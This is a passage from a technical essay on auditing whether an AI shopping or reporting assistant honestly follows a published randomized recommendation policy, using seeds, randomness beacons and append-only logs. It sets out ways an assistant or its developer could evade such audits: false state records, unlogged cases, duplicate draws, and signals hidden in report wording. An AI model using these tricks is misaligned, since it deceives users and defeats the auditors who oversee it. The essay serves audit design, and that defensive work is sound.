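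The text may also reveal the seed too early. Suppose the user has a copy of the model and the seed has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values. She can compute the scores for the assistant's explanation once and test every possible seed against its tokens. If a wrong seed has at most an 85% chance of matching each token, independently of the others, about 150 tokens will usually be enough to identify the right seed and tell her the draw before she decides. The developer can avoid this by using a much longer seed or a separate seed for the report.

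#### Users without the model

Most users cannot run a replay themselves. Karvonen and colleagues note that their tests require the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. Companies can therefore check their own services, and anyone can check a provider of an openly available model, but outsiders cannot check a closed model. The provider must also accept a seed for each request and disclose how its software turns the seed into noise. The open-source servers vLLM and SGLang meet these conditions.

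EigenAI's interface follows OpenAI's format and returns each answer with its seed, a description of the hardware and software, and a signed receipt. The company promises identical output for the same request on the same type of GPU. A seed setting is much less useful without such a promise. Zhao, Yang and colleagues cite tests of hosted models in which the best and worst task scores differed by up to 70% under settings that should have given identical answers.

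Greedy decoding needs no seed, so customers can already use it to check a provider. Karvonen and colleagues did this with five public services for Llama 3.1 8B. Two services differed from the reference, probably in large part because they used an older conversation template, not because they ran the model badly. But greedy decoding cannot test the 3/7 policy, since it always picks the likelier report. A dishonest provider could also run the model correctly only for greedy requests.

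A zero-knowledge proof would let the provider show that it ran the model correctly without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that takes 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A 2024 system takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version, plus 986 seconds to prepare commitments. At the 2024 system's rates, a 2,000-token answer would require about 18 days of proving and 23 days of preparation. In 2026, Alves and colleagues, who sell an alternative, wrote that one pass still takes minutes to hours.

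A one-token report needs only one pass, so a proof might be practical for an annual bank stress test. A proof would be too slow for someone waiting to buy a product, and proofs for larger models would take longer.

### Drawing the report outside the model

The drawing protocol avoids most of these problems by having a small program make the draw. The program compares a whole number with the published threshold and gives the result to the model. When the model makes the draw, the software also in effect compares a random number with a boundary, but that boundary comes from the model's scores and can differ from product to product.

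This difference is more serious than rounding. Language models often miss the probabilities they are asked to follow, as the dice and coin experiments showed. Suppose a model gives "recommended" a probability of 90% for one unsound product and 5% for another. A replay will confirm both reports, although neither probability matches the 3/7 policy. To detect this, the auditor would also have to compute each probability from the scores and compare it with the policy.

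| | Draw inside the model | Draw in an outside program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recommending an unsound product | Depends on the model's scores for that product | 3/7, set by the published threshold |
| What the auditor needs | Weights, full input, seed, sampling method and usually the same type of GPU | Key or proof, outside value and state record |
| Honest mismatches | Possible unless the server uses an exact method | None, apart from software faults |
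| Zero-knowledge proof | Covers the whole model | Covers a keyed function, the commitments and a comparison |
| Checks how the model assessed the product | Yes, if the replay includes the assessment | No |

The last row shows the main advantage of replaying the model. If a developer changes "unsound" to "sound" before the draw, an auditor can detect the change by replaying the assessment, though the replay can't tell her whether the assessment was right. The two methods therefore work well together, with greedy decoding producing the assessment and the program making the draw.

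The program should accept only one request per case number, to prevent redrawing. It should also print the report itself, because a model that receives "not recommended" could still write "recommended", or praise the product so warmly that the user ignores the report. If the developer wants the model to add an explanation, rounding may change its wording between runs, but it cannot change a report that the program has already printed.

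## What public beacons and official lotteries have shown in operation

Even a separate program needs an outside value to make the draw, and a public audit requires a value that neither the developer nor the user could have chosen. Several services publish such values on a fixed schedule, but they differ in whom users must trust and in how they fail.

### The NIST beacon

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a prototype beacon in 2013 and upgraded it in 2018 (NIST 2020). Every 60 seconds, the beacon publishes a "pulse" of 512 new random bits. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, each pulse combines the output of at least two random number generators, one of which works by detecting photons. NIST numbers, time-stamps and signs every pulse. Each pulse also contains the hash of the one before it, so NIST could not alter an old pulse without changing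 all the later ones, and anyone who had kept a copy would notice.

The chain protects only values that NIST has already published. It does not stop NIST from learning a value early, or from generating several and publishing the one it prefers. In the drawing protocol, this matters only if someone at NIST works with the developer, because the draw also depends on the developer's secret key. An insider who had the key could keep generating values until one produced a recommendation for an unsound product.

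Under NIST's draft specification, each pulse also contains a commitment to the random bits that the next pulse will reveal. This lets users combine beacons safely. Suppose two beacons publish their commitments at 12:00 and their values at 12:01, and a policy hashes the two values together. Neither operator can adjust its value after seeing the other's, so the result is unpredictable if at least one of them is honest. An operator could still withhold its own value after seeing the other's, so the policy needs a rule for missing values.

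NIST still calls its beacon a prototype and labels it "Version 2.0 Beta" on a page last updated in February 2025. The specification has remained a draft since 2019, although NIST had planned to finish it in 2022. A request for a pulse that does not exist returns an error.

### drand and the League of Entropy

drand is open-source software that spreads a beacon over many computers, called nodes. The League of Entropy, a group of organizations that volunteer to run nodes, has used it to publish random values since 2020.

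drand's *Concepts* explains the method. During setup, the nodes jointly create a private key, and each receives one share of it, so nobody ever holds the whole key. In each round, every node uses its share to produce a partial signature on the same message. Once anyone has collected enough partial signatures, they can combine them into a full signature and check it against the group's public key. The random value is the hash of that signature. Any large enough set of nodes produces the same signature, so a node cannot change the value by withholding its part.

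"Enough" must be more than half of the nodes. In October 2023 the threshold was 12 of 22, as Romailler (2023) reports in *`quicknet` is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*. According to drand's *Security Model*, a coalition below the threshold learns nothing about future values. A coalition of 12 could recover the key and calculate every future value, but not change any of them. Eleven nodes are enough to halt the beacon, because the other 11 are too few to produce a signature.

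An attacker can also learn a value early without the key. If it runs a node and takes enough other nodes offline that the rest need its partial signature, it can collect their partial signatures, compute the value and delay publication. A developer who did this could read the outside value before committing to the state record. Users should therefore check that the developer published the record before the round's scheduled time, even if the value arrived late.

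#### Naming a future round

The League's original network publishes a value every 30 seconds. A newer one, quicknet, has published one every three seconds since August 2023. Its rounds follow a fixed timetable, so anyone can calculate the number of a future round:

round = ⌊(t − 1,692,803,367) / 3⌋ + 1,

where t is the time in seconds since the start of 1970 and the brackets mean rounding down. The round at noon UTC on 1 January 2027, for example, is number 35,333,812. A developer can name that round in a policy today without knowing its value.

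Quicknet also offers a way to deal with a developer who refuses to open a commitment. Each quicknet signature covers only the round number, so anyone can use timelock encryption to send a message that becomes readable when the League publishes the signature for a chosen round. The assistant could send the opening of its draw with its report, encrypted to a round after the user's deadline. The user could then read it without the developer's help. If the developer had encrypted nonsense, she would find out after the deadline and could treat it as a failed opening. The method relies on the same threshold as the beacon, so 12 colluding operators could read the opening early.

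#### What has gone wrong

The operators report that the beacon is very reliable. Romailler wrote in 2023 that the original network had not missed a value in three years, and drand's status page showed 100% uptime for the 90 days to 28 February 2026. drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020) records that the network kept producing values in December 2020 when a bug stopped the League from expanding from 18 nodes to 22. Most of the published incidents involve the software around the beacon.

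The most serious problem was a flaw that could have given one operator the whole key. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, explains that a version released in June 2024 let nodes send each other commands that should have come only from a node's own operator. A rogue operator could have used this to start a series of resharings, in which the group issues new shares of the same key. By accepting the new terms on behalf of other nodes, the operator could have removed them one by one and lowered the threshold until the operator's own nodes were enough to recover the key. A League member reported the flaw on 18 February 2025, and the developers released a fix the next day. McClurg says an attack would have been immediately obvious and that nobody had exploited the flaw on any major installation.

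A developer who had obtained the key could not have changed drand's values but could have predicted them, which is enough to defeat the drawing protocol. Before committing to its own secret key, the developer could have searched for one that produced low draws.

In a smaller incident, which lasted several hours in December 2024, drand's address for the latest value sometimes returned an older round, according to drand's *Inconsistent `/latest` caching responses* (2024). A program that used whatever it received could have taken a value that was public before the state record was fixed. Requests for a specific round number worked throughout.

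Beacons can also close. The League launched its fastnet network in March 2023 and then found that the network's signatures did not follow the relevant standard. Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet* describes the League's vote to cut fastnet from 21 nodes to 14 and then shut it down. Funding is also uncertain. McClurg writes that the project could not afford to reward people who find bugs, and Karma's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* lists grant milestones for upkeep only to the end of 2026.

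### A quantum beacon

A user of an ordinary beacon has to trust that the operators' equipment is unpredictable. The Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy), which NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder presented in June 2025, provides physical evidence that its source is unpredictable. It measures pairs of entangled photons at two stations 110 metres apart. If each photon carried a predetermined result and the stations could not influence each other, the results could be correlated only up to a certain limit. Correlations above this limit, measured in an experiment called a Bell test, are evidence that the results did not exist in advance for anyone to know.

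In *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage*, Kavuri, Palfree, Reddy and colleagues (2025) extract 512 bits from each successful run, uniform to within an error of 2⁻⁶⁴. Over 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 runs succeeded, or about 186 a day (Nature Asia, 2025). If the assistant treated a failed run as "not recommended", this failure rate would lower the acceptance rate from 60% to 59.8%.

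The operators record each step on public hash chains, which CU Boulder's *Team uses quantum mechanics to make a factory for random number generators* (2025) compares to adding a digital fingerprint to each set of data. Peter Brown, quoted by Nature Asia, notes that anyone trying to change an output unnoticed would have to tamper with the measurement records and the hash chains at several sites at once. Distant users still cannot inspect the equipment, but no single record-keeper can change the records undetected. CURBy also publishes values from a conventional source, so a policy has to specify which series it uses.

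### Withholding in Ethereum's RANDAO

Ethereum, a blockchain, has a built-in beacon called RANDAO. Ethereum's participants deposit currency, known as stake. For each 12-second slot, the protocol randomly chooses one participant, in proportion to stake, as the proposer who may add a block. An epoch is 32 slots. A proposer who adds a block signs the epoch number, and the protocol mixes the hash of that signature into a running value. The value at the end of an epoch determines the proposers for a later one.

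Each proposer has only one valid signature, so it cannot choose its contribution, but it can withhold it by skipping its slot. Someone who controls the last two slots of an epoch can calculate the final value for all four combinations of publishing and skipping, and choose the one they prefer. Controlling the last k slots gives them 2ᵏ values to choose from.

*Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) computes the most that a participant can gain this way. The best strategy yields 5.048% of all slots for a participant with 5% of the stake, 10.19% for one with 10%, and 20.68% for one with 20%. The gains are small because each skipped slot forfeits a block. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) finds that the gains also depend on how blocks are rewarded. A participant with 20% of the stake earns 3.4% more than an honest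 one if every block is worth the same, but 4.8% more if a run of five or more blocks brings a large bonus.

These are long-run averages, and a single valuable draw is easier to influence. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* estimates that colluders who control 33% of validators could secure one chosen slot 99.5% of the time by building up favourable positions over several epochs. In the product example, suppose the developer holds 10% of the stake and the policy takes its outside value from RANDAO. The developer knows its own key, so it can calculate the draw for every combination.

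| Final slots the developer controls | How often | Values to choose from | Chance of recommending an unsound product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 43% |
| 1 | 9% | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 4 | 89% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 8 or more | 99% or more |

Overall, the assistant would recommend 45.5% of unsound products. A recommended product would have a 48.5% chance of being sound, so the user should decline it. The developer would do this only if a sale were worth more to it than the blocks it gave up.

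A skipped slot is public but does not prove manipulation. Alpturer and Weinberg found that proposers missed 0.95% of slots over more than 125,000 epochs, with no noticeable increase at the end of epochs. *Forking the RANDAO* (Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger strategy that also replaces other participants' blocks, and likewise reports no statistically significant traces of manipulation.

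A proposer can manipulate RANDAO by refusing to reveal its contribution. Another commitment would not prevent this, because the proposer's key already determines the contribution. Mixing in a value from an outside beacon after the epoch ends would prevent it, since a proposer would have to decide whether to skip before it could know the result. Alpturer and Weinberg note that this would concentrate trust in whoever runs the beacon. *Unpredictable RANDAO* instead proposes having a committee produce threshold signatures, as drand does, which would reduce the choices from 2ᵏ to k + 1.

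### Two lotteries that failed

Eddie Tipton, who rigged the draw in the Hot Lotto fraud, had written the software. He was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran the game for several US states. He added code to the random number generator that made its output predictable on a few dates each year. In December 2010, he bought a ticket for a draw on one of those dates, and it won a jackpot of more than $14 million. An outside laboratory had certified the generator. The lottery never paid the prize, because the people who tried to claim it would not say who had bought the ticket. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017.

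A commitment alone would not have stopped Tipton. If the association had published a hash of its program, the hash would have matched the rigged version, and he could have predicted a committed seed just as he predicted the real one. Using an outside value published after ticket sales closed would have prevented the fraud, because he could not have known the winning numbers when he bought the ticket. If his code had ignored the outside value, anyone who repeated the calculation would have found different numbers.

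Each year, the US diversity visa lottery selects people who may apply for a limited number of immigrant visas. The law requires the selection to be random. In May 2011, the State Department annulled the results after finding that more than 90% of the winners had applied on the first two days of a 30-day registration period. About 22,000 people had already learned that they had been selected. The department blamed a programming error and held a new draw.

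A faulty program can favour early applicants whatever seed it receives, so a sound random value would not have prevented this. A published rule would have made the error easier to expose. The department could have committed to its list of applications, named a future beacon value, and announced that it would hash that value with each application number and select the lowest results. An applicant from the third week with a very low result could then have shown that she should have won.

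The annulment also resembles redrawing. The fault was plain in this case, but an agency that is allowed to cancel a draw after seeing the winners can keep drawing until it likes the result. To prevent this, the agency would have to announce in advance which faults justify cancelling a draw and which beacon value the replacement will use.

### Audits and automated decisions

Public randomness is most useful to a reporting assistant's auditor when she chooses which reports to open. NIST's list of possible uses for a beacon includes selecting officials for financial audits and assigning court cases to judges. It reasons that auditors cannot steer the selection or be accused of doing so, and that the people they audit cannot know in advance who will be picked. IEEE Spectrum suggests using CURBy for tax audits and jury duty.

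Colorado's election audits already work in this order, with dice instead of a beacon. Counties first submit their electronic records of individual ballots along with a hash of the file. At a public meeting, participants then roll a ten-sided die 20 times, and a published program uses the resulting number to choose which paper ballots officials will compare with the records. A county cannot correct only the records that auditors will check, because it has to submit all of them before anyone knows the number.

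The auditor in the product example could use the same procedure to pick the 59 reports she opens. She would wait until the developer had published every commitment for the day, take a beacon value named in advance, and hash it with each number from 1 to 59 to get the case numbers, skipping any repeats. She would not need a secret value, because the reports are already fixed and nobody gains from knowing the selection.

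*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Kroll, Huey and colleagues, applies these tools to automated decisions, with the visa lottery as one example. In their design, an agency commits to its decision rule before it knows whom the rule will affect. For each decision, it then publishes commitments to the inputs and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produces the outcome from those inputs. If the rule uses a random value, nobody with an interest in the result may control that value. The agency can ensure this by combining a number it has committed to with a public one. A court or oversight body can later order the agency to open the commitments.

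The drawing protocol has nearly the same structure, with the published threshold as the rule and the state record as the input. The main difference is the reason for hiding the random value. A visa lottery could publish its draw as soon as registration closes, but the product recommendation persuades the user only while she does not know the draw. Kroll and colleagues also wrote about conventional programs, whose rules an agency can state exactly. A language model's assessment of a product is harder to specify, so their method fits the small program that makes the assistant's draw better than it fits the model itself.

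### Rules for using a beacon

The policy should identify the beacon value before the developer knows the case. For an annual stress test, it can name an exact round. A shopping assistant's next user could arrive at any time, so its policy needs a rule for choosing the round, such as the first quicknet round scheduled at least 30 seconds after a public log receives the state record. If the log accepts only one record per case, the developer cannot gain by timing the submission, because it does not know the future values. The policy should also contain the beacon's public key. Romailler advises users to build the key into their own software, since an attacker who replaced it could supply any values.

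A missing value should never lead to a new draw. With drand, the program can usually wait, because the signature depends only on the group's key and a fixed message. After an outage, the nodes produce the missing rounds in order, with the same values they would have produced on time. A missing NIST pulse, however, may never appear. If the policy then used the next pulse, anyone able to suppress a pulse could give the assistant a second draw. A safer policy is to set a deadline and report "not recommended" if the value has not arrived by then. The same rule can cover a closed beacon or a value that fails verification. For example, according to Pingoru's *Filecoin incident* (2024), many nodes of the Filecoin storage network stopped syncing in September 2024 with the error "failed to verify beacon", and the incident lasted over two hours.

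The public value should never be the draw itself. If it were, a user who looked it up before deciding would know the draw, and acceptance would fall to 17%. Anyone able to influence the beacon could also aim for a value below 3/7. Combining the public value with a committed secret, as the drawing protocol does, prevents both problems. Only the developer can then tell which values to aim for, so the developer must not be one of the beacon's operators or, if the policy uses RANDAO, hold any stake in Ethereum.

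## What stays unverified when every audit passes

Even if the developer published the policy in advance, the draws are fair, and every commitment an auditor asks to see opened matches, a recommendation may still mean something different from what the policy promises. This is because these checks cover only the steps from the recorded state to the printed report. They don't show whether the recorded state is true, whether the log is complete, or what else the user read before deciding.

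### False state records

Suppose the assistant records 10% of unsound products as sound. Out of 1,000 products, 700 are unsound, and 70 of those enter the log as "sound". The policy recommends all 70, plus 3/7 of the other 630, which is 270. The assistant therefore recommends 340 of the 700 unsound products, or 49%, along with the 300 sound ones. A recommended product is then sound with probability

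300 / 640 ≈ 47%,

so the user should stop accepting recommendations. An auditor who opened all 1,000 cases would still find that every draw was fair and every report matched its record.

An assistant that honestly mistakes 10% of unsound products for sound ones produces the same log. If it also mistakes 10% of sound products for unsound ones, only 45% of recommended products are sound.

As with occasional cheating, the developer can allow for a known error rate by lowering q, here to 36.5%. This works until the error rate reaches 3/7. Above that, a recommended product is less than 50% likely to be sound even if the assistant recommends only products it has recorded as sound, so acceptance drops suddenly from 60% to zero. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* proves that such sudden drops occur, at some prior and some level of credibility, whenever the sender can benefit from persuasion. In its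 central bank example, the firm's average investment falls from 4/3 to 1 as soon as the chance of an independent report drops below two-thirds.

#### Authenticating the state

The developer could have someone else establish the state before the draw, as Azar proposes for stress tests. For instance, a testing laboratory could sign each result, and the drawing program could accept only signed results. The assistant could then no longer alter a record unnoticed, but the user would have to trust that the laboratory is competent and independent of the developer.

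*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) specifies a service for keeping such statements. The issuer signs a statement, and the service checks that it meets the registration rules, adds it to a permanent log and returns a receipt. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to notarization. Like a notary, the service can establish who made a statement, but not whether it is true. They warn that a signature may still pass verification after people have found the information behind it unreliable.

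#### Later outcomes

The simplest test of the records is to count those marked "sound". In the example, these make up 37% of the records instead of 30%. By the earlier sample-size formula, an auditor who knows the true share from another source needs about 275 records to notice the difference. But the assistant could also record 70 sound products as unsound, which would bring the share back to 30%. It would then recommend 600 products, of which only 260 are sound. An assistant that earns the same from every sale gains nothing from this, but one that earns $2 from an unsound product and $1 from a sound one, like the used-car dealer in Lin and Liu, would earn $940 instead of $900.

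Users who keep accepting recommendations eventually learn which products were sound. One unsound product doesn't prove that the assistant is dishonest, since half of the products an honest assistant recommends are also unsound. An auditor relying only on these outcomes would need about 1,600 accepted products to distinguish a rate of 47% from 50%.

She can do much better by opening the state record of each accepted product that turned out to be unsound. If the record contains "sound", it was false. In the original example, 70 of the 340 unsound products that users accepted have false records, so opening 13 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. She needs only about 25 accepted products to get 13 unsound ones. This works because a product falsely recorded as sound always gets a recommendation, so users are likely to buy it and discover that it is unsound.

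In practice, outcomes are often less clear. If 5% of sound products fail through misuse or bad luck, a failure no longer proves that the record was false. The auditor has to compare failure rates among products recorded as sound, which would be 5% for an honest assistant and 23% for the one in the example. Outcomes can also take too long. An assistant that assesses 10-year loans may issue thousands of reports before the first results arrive.

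#### Re-inspection

An independent inspector can examine a sample of products without waiting for outcomes. Of the 370 products recorded as sound, 70 are unsound, so inspecting 15 of the 370 at random gives a 95% chance of finding an unsound one. If the assistant misrecords only 1% of unsound products, the inspector needs to inspect about 130 for the same chance. At that rate, a recommended product is sound 49.7% of the time, still below the user's threshold.

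These numbers assume that the inspector makes no mistakes. An inspector who uses the same AI model as the assistant may make the same errors, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. The product may also have changed since the assessment, for example through a software update.

Inspections can also deter false records. If a sale is worth $1, falsely recording an unsound product as sound raises the chance of a sale from 3/7 to 1, so the false record is worth about 57 cents. If an inspector checks 5% of the products recorded as sound, lying is unprofitable when the developer must pay more than $11.43 for each false record found. Under a policy that recommended only sound products, a false record would be worth the full $1 and the penalty would have to exceed $20, so the 3/7 policy reduces the incentive to lie.

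A receiver who designs the test herself can use the same effect. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study a test whose input an applicant can secretly falsify at a cost. The best test for the receiver sets a stricter standard than she needs, and applicants who meet her real standard falsify to reach the stricter one. The test also randomly approves some applicants who don't meet her real standard, so that they gain less from falsifying. This randomness protects the receiver, whereas in the product example it benefits only the sender. Perez-Richet and Skreta also find that a way of detecting falsification improves the test, though using it fully requires a larger set of possible results.

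### Incomplete case lists

An auditor picks the cases she opens from the developer's list, so a case missing from the list cannot fail her audit. Suppose the assistant follows the protocol for 900 products and recommends the other 100 without logging them. A recommended product is then only 47% likely to be sound, the same as when the assistant ignores the policy in 10% of cases.

Auditing standards distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies this distinction to AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending email. Hashes and signatures protect the entries in a log, but they cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Many existing agents lack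 even tamper evidence. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

Omissions may be a bigger practical problem than false entries. Dai and colleagues note that drug companies falsify trial data less often than they hide or delay it, and that falsification usually brings harsher penalties. They cite Merck, which delayed releasing trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and GSK, which concealed evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

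#### Duplicates and timing

A developer can also get a second draw by logging the same product twice. If "Model X" gets an unfavourable draw, the developer can enter "Model X (2027 edition)" under a new case number and advertise the new result. Both entries are valid, and the auditor will notice only if she recognizes the two names as the same product. A rule that allows one draw per product therefore needs an identifier that the developer doesn't control. A hash of the product's software would not be enough, because even a trivial change produces a new hash.

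Products that really do change need new assessments, which lets the developer exploit the timing. Suppose it reassesses a product one month after an unfavourable report but one year after a recommendation, with a fresh draw each time. An unsound product then spends

(3/7 × 12) / (3/7 × 12 + 4/7 × 1) = 90%

of its time with a recommendation. A user who looks at a random moment would find that only 32% of recommended products are sound. Every draw is fair, and every assessment appears in the log. To prevent this, the policy has to set the dates of reassessments in advance, or tie them to events that the developer doesn't control.

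#### Append-only logs

The operator of an append-only log can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. The usual design is a Merkle tree, which hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, which takes about 10 hashes for 1,000 entries and 20 for a million. Another proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. If readers compare the roots they receive, the operator cannot show them different logs undetected.

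Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, has used this design to protect billions of website certificates. *Right to History* (2026) applies it to the actions of AI agents and cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

If the developer also numbers the cases consecutively and publishes each day's final number, a missing entry leaves a visible gap. A user can then refuse any report that comes without proof of a log entry. This stops the assistant from recommending 100 products without logging the recommendations, as long as users or their software check for the proof. The log's dates would also show the uneven schedule of reassessments.

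However, the developer assigns a number only when it makes an entry. An assessment that it leaves out of the log gets no number, so there is no gap in the sequence. To detect such omissions, Zhao recommends comparing the log with a record that someone else keeps and that every relevant action must reach.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented law firm whose agent emails documents. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. An auditor compares the agent's own log with the approvals on a separate server and the deliveries at the mail gateway. For one email, the agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation, but the server held no approval. If the server's records are complete, that email alone disproves the firm's claim. For another email, a storage migration destroyed the relevant records, so the auditor can't tell whether a person approved it. Although one clear exception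 can refute a claim about every case, supporting such a claim requires evidence that the records cover every case.

The same comparison works for the assistant's reports, because each one has to leave the developer's system to reach a user. It works less well for assessments, which may leave no trace outside that system. If the developer rents its model from another company, the bills might show 1,400 assessments when the log contains only 1,000. A developer that runs its own model has no such outside record. Regulation is unlikely to solve this soon. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would confirm or refute a given claim.

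### Information in the wording

Even if the log is complete, the assistant can change what a report means by adding text to it. Suppose the program prints "recommended", and the assistant adds "an excellent choice" for 80% of the sound products it recommends and 40% of the unsound ones, and "good value" for the rest. The table shows the result for 1,000 products.

| What the user reads | Sound | Unsound | Chance that the product is sound |
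|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, an excellent choice | 240 | 120 | 67% |
| Recommended, good value | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Not recommended | 0 | 400 | 0% |

A user who has learned this pattern accepts only the "excellent" products, so her acceptance rate falls from 60% to 36%. Her decisions are right 82% of the time instead of 70%. An audit of the draws won't detect the change, because the assistant still recommends exactly 3/7 of unsound products.

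Wording can also mislead the user. Suppose the assistant adds "although we found no serious faults" to 100 of the 400 unfavourable reports. Under the policy, a product without a recommendation is certain to be unsound, but a user who hasn't worked this out might accept those 100 as well. Only 43% of the products she accepts would then be sound. Having an AI system read the reports for her may not be a reliable safeguard. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an AI agent approved requests more often when the requesting agent included a false claim.

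Checking each sentence for truth is not enough either. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) analyses a sender who wants a naive receiver to believe that one thing causes another. The sender can sometimes create this false belief by correcting a real mistake elsewhere in the receiver's understanding. The method fails if the receiver's own data clearly show that the causation runs the other way. Similarly, an assistant might correct a user's mistake about battery life in a way that leads her to overrate an unsound phone.

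Language models may reveal the state unintentionally. In the cheap-talk experiments by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, telling the models to maximize their own payoff instead of being honest barely changed how much their messages revealed. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that an instruction will keep the state out of an explanation.

The same experiments show how easily an automated check can miss information in a text. In one condition, GPT-5.5 divided the scale into seven intervals and stated their exact boundaries in 80% of its messages. The original analysis used only the first number in each message, so it detected only two levels. Another program, which compared messages by their general meaning, found almost no information in those that stated a precise number. An auditor's software could make similar mistakes with product descriptions. Replaying the text from its seed would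 show only that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues do mention parallel research on using their method to find hidden messages in model output.

#### Templates and explanations

The fixed sentence suggested earlier is still the safest choice, but it gives the user no reasons.

As a compromise, a separate model could write the explanation from the report and the product's public data sheet, without access to the state record. The explanation can't reveal more about the state than the report and data sheet do. It could include the fact that a printer fits the user's desk and works with her computer, but not the results of the assistant's tests. The developer could send her those results once she can no longer return the printer.

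These restrictions may not benefit the user. In the two-phrase example, the leak improves her decisions, and a template would mainly protect the developer's sales. She gains from a template only if free text would mislead her. If people need reasons before they act, as they do for medical treatment, it seems better to drop the random policy and disclose the state.

### Contact outside the protocol

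A strict template covers only the report. The same company may run a shop, send promotional emails and operate a customer service chatbot, and any of these could influence the user before she decides. If the chatbot tells her the draw, acceptance falls to 17%. If the shop's search page lists sound products first, the ranking reveals part of the state. The emails could promote the products that the assistant did not recommend.

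The company could also get extra draws by running two assistants under different brand names, each with its own key, log and draws. There is a 67% chance that at least one of them recommends a given unsound product, and the company can advertise whichever one does. Each assistant would pass a complete audit of its own log. The policy should require one draw per product across all of the company's systems and list those systems, but an outsider has no sure way to confirm that the list is complete.

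An audit also checks only what the company's claim covers. Zhao's auditable version of the law firm's claim about "every external email" covers only emails with attachments, in one month, under one version of the rules. Similarly, "every report in our app follows the policy" can be true even if reports on the company's website don't follow it.

Restricting access to the state record would reduce the risk. If only the assessing model and the drawing program can read it, the shop and the chatbot can't reveal it. But the developer controls that access, and users have to trust what the developer says about who has it.

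An auditor who later learns the states can test for leaks indirectly. Among recommended products, users should accept sound and unsound ones equally often, because nothing they are supposed to see distinguishes the two. Suppose users accepted 45 of 50 sound products that were recommended, but only 30 of 50 unsound ones. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so some information about the state must have reached the users. That information may have come from the wording, another of the company's systems, or an innocent source such as customer reviews. The test also does not detect pressure unrelated to the state, such as a countdown timer on every product page.

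### Checks for each part of the claim

The table compares the five parts of the claim "I follow this policy" with the available checks. "Trusted" means a check gives the user no evidence about that part, so without another check she has to take the developer's word for it. None of the five parts covers additional wording or outside contact, so she would have to consider those separately even if the developer could prove all five.

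| Part of the claim | Log entries, openings and proofs | Counts of reports and outcomes | Independent re-inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The sender fixed the policy before it learned the state | Proved that the policy came before the log entry; trusted that the sender had not assessed the product earlier | Statistically testable if the sender fitted the policy to each product | Trusted |
| 2. The sender entered the true state | Trusted | Statistically testable | Statistically testable; a clear mismatch proves a single record false |
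| 3. The draw was fair | Proved, if nobody leaked or steered the outside value | Statistically testable | Trusted |
| 4. The report follows from the policy, the state and the draw | Proved for each case that the developer opens or supplies a proof for | Statistically testable | Trusted |
| 5. There was no second draw | Proved for a single log entry; trusted for duplicates and other systems | Statistically testable | Trusted |
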